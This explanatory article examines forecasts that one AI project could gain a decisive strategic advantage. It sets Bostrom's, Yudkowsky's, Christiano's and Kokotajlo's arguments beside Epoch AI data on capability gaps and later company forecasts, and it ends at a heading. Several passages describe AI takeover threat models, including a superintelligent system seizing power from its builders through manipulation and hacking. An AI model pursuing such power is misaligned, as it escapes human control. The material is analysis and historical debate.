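# Will one AI project pull far ahead? Forecasts of a decisive lead and the observed closeness of rivals

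## What a decisive lead means and the ways to state a gap

Several companies build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and at any moment one of them has the most capable system. Writers have long asked how large such a lead can grow and whether it can become permanent. From the 1960s to the 2010s, some expected that the first team to build a system able to improve itself would leave all others behind and might then hold lasting power over them. Since 2023, however, the leading developers have mostly been weeks or months apart, and Chinese developers, along with those that publish their models for anyone to use, have followed within about a year or less.

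The forecasts concern power, while the record consists of test scores and release dates. Comparing them takes some vocabulary from each side.

### Decisive strategic advantage, singleton and takeoff

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis). The actor could be a state, a company or an AI system acting for itself.

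Complete domination requires a great deal of power, and how much depends on the circumstances. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require far more than the power to destroy. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, commenters debated whether the United States could have dominated the world during the short period when it alone had atomic bombs. One argued that it could have done so by striking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union would have survived this, as it had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace found the American case plausible but pointed out that the United States was already a large fraction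 of the world, and that a small group would have had a much harder time.

A holder of a decisive strategic advantage could go on to form a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and he saw a technological breakthrough as only one of several routes to it. He also thought a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge, and this possible permanence is a large part of why people worry about a lead of a few months.

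*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length, and the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* gives his boundaries: minutes to days for a fast one, months or years for a moderate one, decades or centuries for a slow one. His model of the process fits on a line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

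Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, each gain adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. He expected that "a single project would undergo the transition alone" if the competing projects had not joined forces beforehand. The economist Robin Hanson quoted this passage in his review on the blog Overcoming Bias.

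Whether a rival's *lag* matters therefore depends on how long the takeoff lasts. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the rival reaching the same level. If a rival is seven months behind, a one-week takeoff would be over before the rival had begun its own. In a twenty-year takeoff, the same rival would follow closely behind the leader for almost the whole period.

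### Why a commercial lead is something else

A company has an ordinary commercial lead when its product is better than its rivals' for a while. It sells more, charges more and attracts investors, but its rivals stay in business and keep buying chips and hiring staff, and courts, regulators and armies keep all their powers. The lead lasts until the rivals catch up. With a decisive lead, that might never happen, because an agency with a large enough advantage, Bostrom wrote, could use its technological superiority to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter for its security.

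Commenters on Grace's post discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize everyone else's. Another commenter objected that the team need not outgrow the whole economy, because beating a few armies, or stealing faster than the world produces, might be enough. Christiano did allow that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if some resource, such as AI research capacity, suddenly became far more valuable. For him the main question was whether the change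 would be abrupt and surprise most of the world.

The same distinction applies to states. Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" than an opponent is not enough to subjugate it, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence. Iraq fits less well than the other two, since the invasion did remove the government. Much current writing about a race between the United States and China uses looser phrases. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring "a decisive military advantage". Mateusz treats such phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term, but their wording is weaker, because a country could be sure of winning a war against its main rival and still be unable to govern the world.

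### Between companies, between closed and open models, between countries

"The gap in AI" can refer to at least three different distances. The examples below use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index fits one statistical model to many AI systems' results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to estimate how capable each system is and how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that educational testers developed this technique to compare students who took different exams. Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

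A *frontier developer* is a company whose best model is at or close to the highest capability reached anywhere at that date. A company can lose this status. Meta is one of the richest companies in the field, but its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scores more than eleven points below the model Google DeepMind had released less than two weeks earlier. The gaps between frontier developers can be very small. Epoch AI lists four leading models from late 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 13 November (150.2), Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November (154.0), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November (149.9) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December (152.0). Epoch's uncertainty ranges for all four overlap, so even their order is uncertain.

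Most leading American companies keep their best models closed, which means customers can use them only through the company's own service. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and modify it. The gap between closed and open models can exist within a single company. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored 139.6 on the index, and two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150. A narrower version of the measure counts only open models small enough to run on a consumer's own graphics card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the delay for these models at no more than a year.

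**The United States and China.** This measure compares the best model from each country, whoever made it. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap between open and closed models is similar because, according to Epoch, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the frontier American ones are closed. This overlap depends on company policy and could end if the policies change. Alibaba already sells access to Qwen3-Max, a closed model that scores about the same as the best Chinese open models of autumn 2025.

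The gap between countries is an upper limit on the leading company's lead, though people often quote it as the lead itself. If the leading company is American and the best Chinese model is seven months behind, the company's nearest rival anywhere is at most seven months behind, and probably closer, because other American developers lie in between. The gap between countries can therefore be wide even when no company has much of a lead.

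### Time, points and computing power

Analysts state each of these gaps in months, in benchmark points or as a ratio of computing power. Four models from Epoch AI's data can be compared in all three units. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most developers do not publish it, and Epoch marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | Training compute (operations) |
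|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | unknown |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | 6 November 2025 | 145.1 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 | unknown |

Measured in time, Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind o3, the American model that had already passed its level. Measured in points, it was about five behind GPT-5 on the day it was released. Twelve days later, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which left Kimi K2 Thinking nine points behind the best American model, though Moonshot's model had not changed. GPT-5 took roughly 16 times as much computing power to train as Kimi K2 Thinking (arithmetic from Epoch's estimates).

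Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute scores on the index are meaningless by themselves, but that the scale is linear, so a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. It adds that when Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

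Time converts to points through the pace of the frontier:

gap in points = lag in years × points gained per year

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace at about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a lag of seven months is 7/12 × 15 = 8.75, or about 9 points. On the rough METR anchor, nine points is a little under two doublings, so the leader's model would complete tasks somewhat more than three times as long as the follower's. Epoch AI also gives a pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes a seven-month lag about 8 points.

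The choice of pace matters much more for longer gaps. A seven-month gap is about nine points at the recent pace, but fewer than five at the pace before April 2024, when the frontier gained only about 8 points a year. At that older pace, a nine-point gap is more than thirteen months. Anyone who compares gaps from different years has to state whether the months or the points held steady, because both cannot hold steady when the pace changes.

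A gap in computing power is hard to convert this way. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about a fifth of the compute of the original GPT-4 and scored about 13 points more. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so researchers often use *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Effective compute tracks capability more closely, but outsiders can rarely observe a company's algorithms, so most of the ratios people cite compare raw computing power. A ratio of 16 compares how much computing power each developer used for training, and is a poor guide to how many months separate their results.

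The conversion from months to points also assumes a steady pace, whereas the older forecasts predicted that the pace would change. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) disputes the argument that no project will gain such an advantage. According to that argument, growth will be continuous and spread over many projects, trade and theft will carry technology between them, and the leader will always have rivals who are only slightly less powerful and will combine against it. Rivals have stayed close since 2023, as the argument predicts, but people still did most of the research in that period. If AI systems take over that work, seven months might bring far more progress than nine points' worth, and it is unclear whether the small gaps of recent years are evidence about the gaps that would open then.

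## The case for one project pulling far ahead, and the first objections

The idea that a small lead could become an enormous one grew out of an older idea that a machine might improve itself. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and the new machine could then design an even better one. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He was sure it would follow once the first ultraintelligent machine existed, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

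Good expected the explosion to leave human intelligence far behind, but he did not argue that the builders of the first machine would leave other builders behind. Later writers added that claim. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post on the history of the idea, names the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised Good's thought in the 1990s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving system might complete its takeoff in days or even hours. He also coined the term "pivotal act" for using a well-behaved AI to halt every competing project, which would require a leader that its competitors could not stop.

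In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project would pull far ahead in a long series of blog posts. A book now collects these posts with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate and Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In the posts, Yudkowsky claimed that a "fast, local increase in capability" was likely at some point. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "local" he meant inside one system, while the rest of the world carried on at its old pace. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, treated the same question more cautiously, as a comparison between two lengths of time.

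The argument that these writers built up needs five premises:

1. AI progress jumps, or becomes so fast that a system goes from human level to far beyond it in a short time.
2. The leader's gains feed its own research, so it speeds up before anyone else does.
3. Rivals cannot copy the leader's advances in time to stay close.
4. The lead outlasts the takeoff, so the leader finishes while its nearest rival is still far from finishing.
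5. The lead converts into power over everyone else.

Good's passage contains only two of the five premises, fast progress and feedback. Yudkowsky believed all five. Bostrom left the speed of progress partly open and made most of the other premises depend on it. Their critics attacked different premises, and a person can accept four of the five and still reject the conclusion.

### Fast progress, or a jump

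Yudkowsky drew much of his case for a jump from human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and shares most of its structure, yet only humans have writing, engines and rockets. He inferred that a modest improvement in a mind's design can bring a huge gain in its abilities.

Bostrom's reasons had more to do with engineering. He argued that by the time someone writes human-level software, the world may already have enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. The new system could use the internet as a ready-made library. Once the system had proved itself, its owners could buy more hardware and might easily multiply its computing power a thousandfold or more.

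Yudkowsky, at least, was picturing something quite unlike today's systems. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, he and others who thought about advanced AI at the time were sceptical of deep learning, the method of training large networks on data that all the leading developers now use. They considered an explicitly programmed AI more feasible. Such a program could test improvements to itself in rapid succession because it would need no lengthy training run. Bostrom also considered the possibility that the first human-level system would come from a large project using supercomputers that would be expensive to multiply, and for this reason among others he would not exclude a slow takeoff. Today's industry looks much more like that large project than like a small team with a clever program.

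Robin Hanson had worked as an AI researcher for nine years before he became an economist, and he doubted that any single insight into the design of minds would matter so much. Grace quotes him recalling that he had never seen the choice of one reasonable architecture over another make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered more. But Hanson did not rule out rapid growth. Bostrom cites his estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. One more change of the same size would have the economy doubling about every two weeks. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such growth would take place in one project or across the economy.

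Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* made the fullest early case against a sudden jump in AI capability. He had already argued in 2014 that a small team would need an implausibly large gain in productivity to outgrow the world. In the essay, he argued that before anyone has an extremely capable AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that is already transforming the economy. He defined "slow takeoff" as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which people could check against statistics. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so "slow" only means that a period of rapid growth comes before the fastest growth. In the fast takeoff he argued against, earlier systems would have had little effect, and whoever built the first extremely capable one would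 hold a decisive strategic advantage.

He also responded to the argument from chimpanzees, saying that natural selection was not selecting them for their ability to invent technology, so that ability could appear abruptly once selection happened to favour it. AI companies look for useful abilities at every stage and pay for small improvements, so their systems should gain such abilities gradually.

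Yudkowsky and Christiano resumed the dispute in written conversations published in November 2021. Yudkowsky argued that regulation and slow-moving industries would keep AI out of most of the economy until very powerful systems arrived, so the run-up might never show in economic statistics. Christiano still expected smooth trends. They struggled to find a near-term event they clearly disagreed about, but one was whether an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores within days of each other. The result favours Yudkowsky on speed, but only modestly, because his probability was about twice Christiano's and neither man thought it likely. It does not support the idea of a lone leader, since two companies reached the score at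 nearly the same time.

### Gains that feed the leader's own research

In a more detailed version of his formula for the speed of a takeoff, Bostrom splits the effort that goes into improving a system into three parts:

total effort = the system's own effort + the project's effort + the rest of the world's effort

At first the system contributes almost nothing. The *crossover* comes when its own effort exceeds the other two combined. After that, the feedback between its ability and its effort drives most of its improvement.

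He illustrates this with a simple case. Suppose that people's effort stays constant, that the system doubles in ability every 18 months, and that improving it becomes easier in proportion to its ability. If *I* is the system's ability and *c* is the constant human effort, its growth before it can help with its own design is

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*

and once it puts all its ability into improving itself, this becomes

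d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

At the crossover the system's effort equals the human effort, so the total has doubled. The next doubling of ability takes 7.5 months instead of 18. A little under 18 months after the crossover, the system is a thousand times as able as it was at the crossover. At 18 months the formula gives infinity, but it no longer applies by then because a real system would run into physical limits first. Bostrom offers this as an illustration and points out that many other curves are possible.

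The equation also shows what would happen to a follower on exactly the same path, six months behind. While both systems double every 18 months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 26% more able. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold from its crossover, the follower has grown a little less than fourfold from its own, and the leader is about 260 times as able, though still only six months ahead (arithmetic from Bostrom's equation).

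Grace objected that if most of a system's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, then the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast. A leader would then reach the crossover with only a small lead. Christiano made the related point in a 2018 essay that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Many companies would have the mediocre kind, and all of them would be using it to speed up their research.

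Yudkowsky, the strongest advocate of a sudden takeoff, compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile. If each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one other on average, the reaction dies away, and if it sets off slightly more than one, the reaction grows. The comparison explains why a small change could matter a great deal, but it doesn't show which side of the threshold AI research is on. His 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treated this as an unsolved problem. He wanted to find the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking power a system gains by using thinking power to improve itself. Nobody had measured this, and he asked both sides to write down their growth curves and say which ones historical evidence already contradicted.

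### Whether rivals can copy

A leader gains little from its own research if everyone else learns the results. Bostrom granted that imitation works against a leader, and that governments might tax it, seize it or break it up under competition law. But he did not think that imitation gets easier the further behind a rival falls, because a project using outdated technology might be unable to use anything the leader invents next. He compared this to a cycling race, where a rider just behind the leader is sheltered by the leader's slipstream but one who drops too far back is not. A leader with a large enough margin might also stop its secrets leaking, or sabotage its competitors.

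Bostrom added that an AI could keep secrets better than a company can, because all its parts would share its goals and competitors would find no disgruntled employees to hire or bribe. But he accepted that the usual troubles of large organisations, including the difficulty of keeping trade secrets, would hold back a project for as long as people ran it, so this advantage would come late.

Hanson thought the incentives favored sharing instead. In his 2008 post "Shared AI Wins", he argued that systems built to common standards, whose makers could exchange parts and improvements, would outdo a system whose makers kept everything to themselves, because each participant would benefit from the others' work. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs of different designs could swap skills so easily. In a 2014 piece for Grace's reading group, Christiano objected that a small group with better technology will still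 do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. He added that the group will usually sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more the more widely people use it. He thought Bostrom had to show why AI would be an exception.

Bostrom thinks that even a rival with good intelligence on the leader would not catch up at once, because it might need many months to switch to the leader's approach if that turned out to be better. One member of the reading group questioned this, since a government that could watch a project closely might also get its code and run it. Another replied that the code might work only on the leader's machines, and that the rival might take some time to accept that its own approach was worse.

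Bostrom's historical examples mostly count against lasting secrecy. China did keep its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, punishing anyone who gave the method away with death, and Europeans learned to make porcelain about a thousand years after the Chinese. But more recent delays have shrunk to years or months. Even successful secrecy may not preserve a lead. British government cryptographers discovered two central ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academic researchers found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

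### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

Bostrom tests whether a leader would win outright by comparing a rival's lag with the length of the takeoff. If the lag is longer, the leader finishes its takeoff before the rival starts.

Using this test requires some idea of how large the margins between projects tend to be. Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important, though he calls his figures for the margins very approximate.

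| Technology | First | Second | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
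| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The figure for the fusion bomb does not match the dates beside it. It matches November 1955, when the Soviet Union first tested a two-stage weapon like the American one. The device it tested in 1953 was simpler.

Bostrom concluded from these cases that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The evidence is thin because all six races were between the same two governments, over hardware that needed factories and test sites, and in many of them spies and published information helped the laggard. Bostrom thought large software projects might be a better comparison but found it hard to give clear examples, since companies release software in instalments and competing programs seldom do exactly the same things. Three of the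 six gaps are also three years or longer, while the other three are four months or shorter, so if a takeoff lasted a year, only the long gaps would give the leader enough time to finish alone.

Bostrom then refined the test. The number of projects in takeoff at once matters less than how close together they are at the end, and a takeoff that starts slowly and then accelerates will widen the gap between them. In his example, a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach what he calls strong superintelligence. A second project is six months behind. Their takeoffs overlap for half a year, but the leader finishes in month 12, three months before the second project reaches its crossover. Bostrom thought the leader could use those three months to disable its competitor and make its position permanent.

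In this example the lead has to be longer than the final stretch, from the crossover to the end, but not longer than the whole takeoff. With a lead of two months, the follower would reach its own crossover in month 11, before the leader had finished. If the final stretch took three months, the few weeks that separated the leading American models in late 2025 would not have been enough, but the average lag of seven months between Chinese and American models would have been, provided the follower's progress did not speed up in the meantime. The three-month figure is Bostrom's supposition, and neither he nor anyone else had evidence of how long such a stretch would last.

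His conclusions vary with the speed of the takeoff. He called it "highly unlikely" that two projects would be close enough to go through a fast takeoff together, and thought it highly likely that several would go through a slow one together. He thought a medium takeoff "could easily go either way", although the late acceleration in his example raises the leader's chances. His expectation that a single project would win therefore depends on his judgement that a fast or medium takeoff is more likely than a slow one. He warned in the preface that many of the points in the book were probably wrong.

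### From a lead to power

Bostrom thought that a project in control of the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. He listed six abilities that could each give a system great influence: improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing wealth. A system that could improve its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other five. He stressed that the system itself might end up with the power and use it against the project that built it.

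Bostrom argued that people with the power to dominate the world might be less likely than an AI to use it. People hesitate before gambles with enormous stakes, and they often follow rules that forbid certain actions whatever the benefits. Conspirators also have reason to fear each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could later do the same to the remaining twenty-five. An AI that acts as a single agent would not have this problem and might not have the other inhibitions either.

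Bostrom took the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a rough precedent. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who wanted the United States to launch a first strike or threaten one. The government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union would have been outvoted. Bostrom thought the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in this period. If so, it let the advantage lapse. He believed that a leader with far greater technological superiority, able to disarm everyone else without bloodshed, would be much more tempted to use its advantage.

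Grace pointed out that the step to power could also fail if different people owned or directed different copies of an AI program. The program could then be worth more than all human labour combined and still not dominate anything. A company might sell its AI to thousands of customers around the world, for example, but the copies would work for those customers. Bostrom himself expected that a government would likely nationalise any project on its territory that it thought was close to a takeoff. In that case the country would hold the advantage, not the company that did the research.

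### Kokotajlo's case for a slow takeoff, and his mistake

In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's gradual picture, in which the future resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but argued that one project could still dominate. Even then, he thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or a single AI would become able to take a decisive strategic advantage. He treated whether it would use that ability as a separate question, and mostly feared that an AI with bad goals inside the leading project would use it.

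His argument starts from military history, though he admitted that he was no historian. He claimed that several times in the past three centuries, one country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane from any year in the twentieth century would have met little resistance from the planes of thirty years before. If a thirty-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, then a lead of three years, or even 0.3 years, should be enough in a world moving 10 to 100 times faster. Leads of that length are common among technology projects today.

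The leader would then have to keep its lead for a few years. In Kokotajlo's model, each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use its own hoard and everything that anyone has published, so the project with the largest hoard always has the most ideas to work with. It can therefore pull ahead even though the rest of the world together discovers far more. He did not expect leaks to become 10 or 100 times as frequent, because the leakers would still be people working in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb. He also did not think investors would force the leader to sell its discoveries, because DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

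In his scenario, the leader has a one-year lead, which leaks and sales cut to six months midway through the takeoff. He wrote that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But his multiplier of 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years, and most of that range is below the thirty years his historical cases supported.

Christiano answered in the comments that a project that refuses to sell its discoveries gives up money it could spend on computers and researchers, and so falls behind projects that do sell. In a fast-growing economy, its backers would also soon be poor compared with its competitors' backers. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project. Another commenter objected that the thirty-year figure came from the history of great powers. A company spending a billion dollars a year controls about one hundred-thousandth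 of the world economy and would need a far longer lead than a large country.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks, and the other is the time the follower will need to get them. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. As far as he could tell, none of the commenters had found this error.

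Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a field produces 100 ideas a year, that domination takes a lead of 3,000 ideas, and that the leader has 300 ideas nobody else has. The leader is three years ahead and would need to be thirty years ahead to dominate. Now the whole field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, and nearly all the new ideas become public. Both the lead in ideas and the number needed for domination stay the same, but the leader is now only about four months ahead and would need to be three years ahead. Kokotajlo had noticed that the lead needed for domination would shrink in years, but he had missed that the leader's actual lead would shrink by the same factor.

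Kokotajlo compares projects that hoard all their discoveries to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows while the delay stays at three seconds. The two projects in the calculation from Bostrom's equation behave like this, which is why a constant six-month lag could turn into a 260-fold difference. But if the leader makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, most of its acceleration comes from research that speeds up its rival equally. The distance grows only a little, and the delay shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo estimated that holding a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

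The correction makes the argument depend on how much of a leader's progress comes from its own unshared work. Kokotajlo told a commenter that his conclusion still held, because a slow takeoff could give someone a decisive advantage, but that his argument for it had become almost an argument for the opposite. He still believed that the lead needed for domination shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. He also thought that leaks and spying would speed up less than research, but he was no longer sure that this would offset the effect he had missed.

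Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. But he had doubts about whether a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not need to fight a government, because it could use its technology to take one over through lobbying and activism. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be in a position to dominate. His critics had assumed a winner would need to do half of all research.

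## Forecasts of a lasting lead made by companies and analysts since 2023

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom made their forecasts before anyone could buy access to a general-purpose AI system. That changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a network that learns by predicting text. By spring 2023, a company was also forecasting a leader that nobody could catch, in its fundraising material.

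Forecasts made since 2023 are easier to score than earlier ones because most include a date, a length of time or a stated cause. They are also mostly about countries, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote mainly about projects.

### What companies told investors

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck by Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. In it, Anthropic forecast that the companies that built the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for any rival to catch up in later rounds of development (AIwire 2023). Anthropic expected these models to begin automating large parts of the economy.

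The lead was expected to come mainly from money. Anthropic wanted about $5 billion over two years and planned a model costing about $1 billion. Presumably a company that could afford such a model would earn enough from it to pay for the next one, while others dropped out. Anthropic also hinted at self-improvement in the deck, describing its planned model as an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this line. It referred to constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and correct its own answers according to written principles. The method reduces the human labour needed for training, but it is far from a system that designs its successor.

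The forecast would be wrong if a company that was behind in 2026 drew level in 2027 or later. Close competition among the leaders is consistent with it, because Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI are still close rivals, and investors have valued them similarly. Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest valuation, from March, was $852 billion. The later rounds of development covered by the deck have barely begun, so its main claim remains untested.

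In April 2026 OpenAI made a narrower claim, telling investors that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported. The following week Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on computing capacity from Amazon. To make up its shortage, it also signed a deal for capacity from Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor that develops its own models, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. OpenAI had claimed only an ordinary commercial lead, which rivals could reduce by renting capacity.

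### Months, years and military power

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, moved the argument from companies to states. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country the kind of superiority the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

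His argument relied on automated research, in which billions of AI scientists and engineers might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead would equal a little over ten years of twentieth-century progress, and a lead of two or three years would match the gap in the Gulf War. It follows from his figures that a one-year lead would not match that gap, and that a three-month lead would equal only two or three years of ordinary progress.

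Aschenbrenner made his best-known claim, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", conditional on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superintelligent systems might then be enough by themselves for a decisive advantage, before their owners had deployed them widely. He suggested that they could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking, or control small drone swarms that threatened every opposing leader.

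The claim about a lead of months would fail if AI systems took over most AI research and still needed years to get from human level to far beyond it. The claim about a lead of years would still hold in that case, but it would fail if the weaker side kept a working nuclear deterrent, which Aschenbrenner did not expect.

He was much less sure that the United States would keep its lead. He thought Western companies' better algorithms might soon give them as much advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought their security was so poor that China could easily steal the algorithms, or steal an automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. China might also build faster, because in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He warned against dismissing China, recalling that OpenAI had looked far ahead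 of Google in late 2022 but that Google was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

An EA Forum post that shares the series' name, *Situational Awareness* (2026), grades his main predictions against evidence from mid-2026. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. This is one person's grading, but the failed prediction matters to the argument about leads because a trailing project can use a published model without stealing anything.

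Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". The advantage would come from economic and military strength that kept autocracies from undermining or conquering them. In the best case this would bring an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. In a later essay on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, he again suggested that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

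Amadori and colleagues explain this expectation by the kind of feedback Bostrom described, in which the side with the better AI researchers improves them faster, so any gap keeps growing. But the calculation from Bostrom's equation showed that a gap in ability can grow while the follower stays the same number of months behind, so the follower may still reach the same abilities later.

Amodei's forecast is the hardest of these to score, because he gave no date and did not say how large a lead democracies would need or for how long. It would count against the forecast if an autocracy caught up after democracies had gained a clear lead in powerful AI, so the forecast would remain untested if they never gained one.

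### Leads with numbers attached

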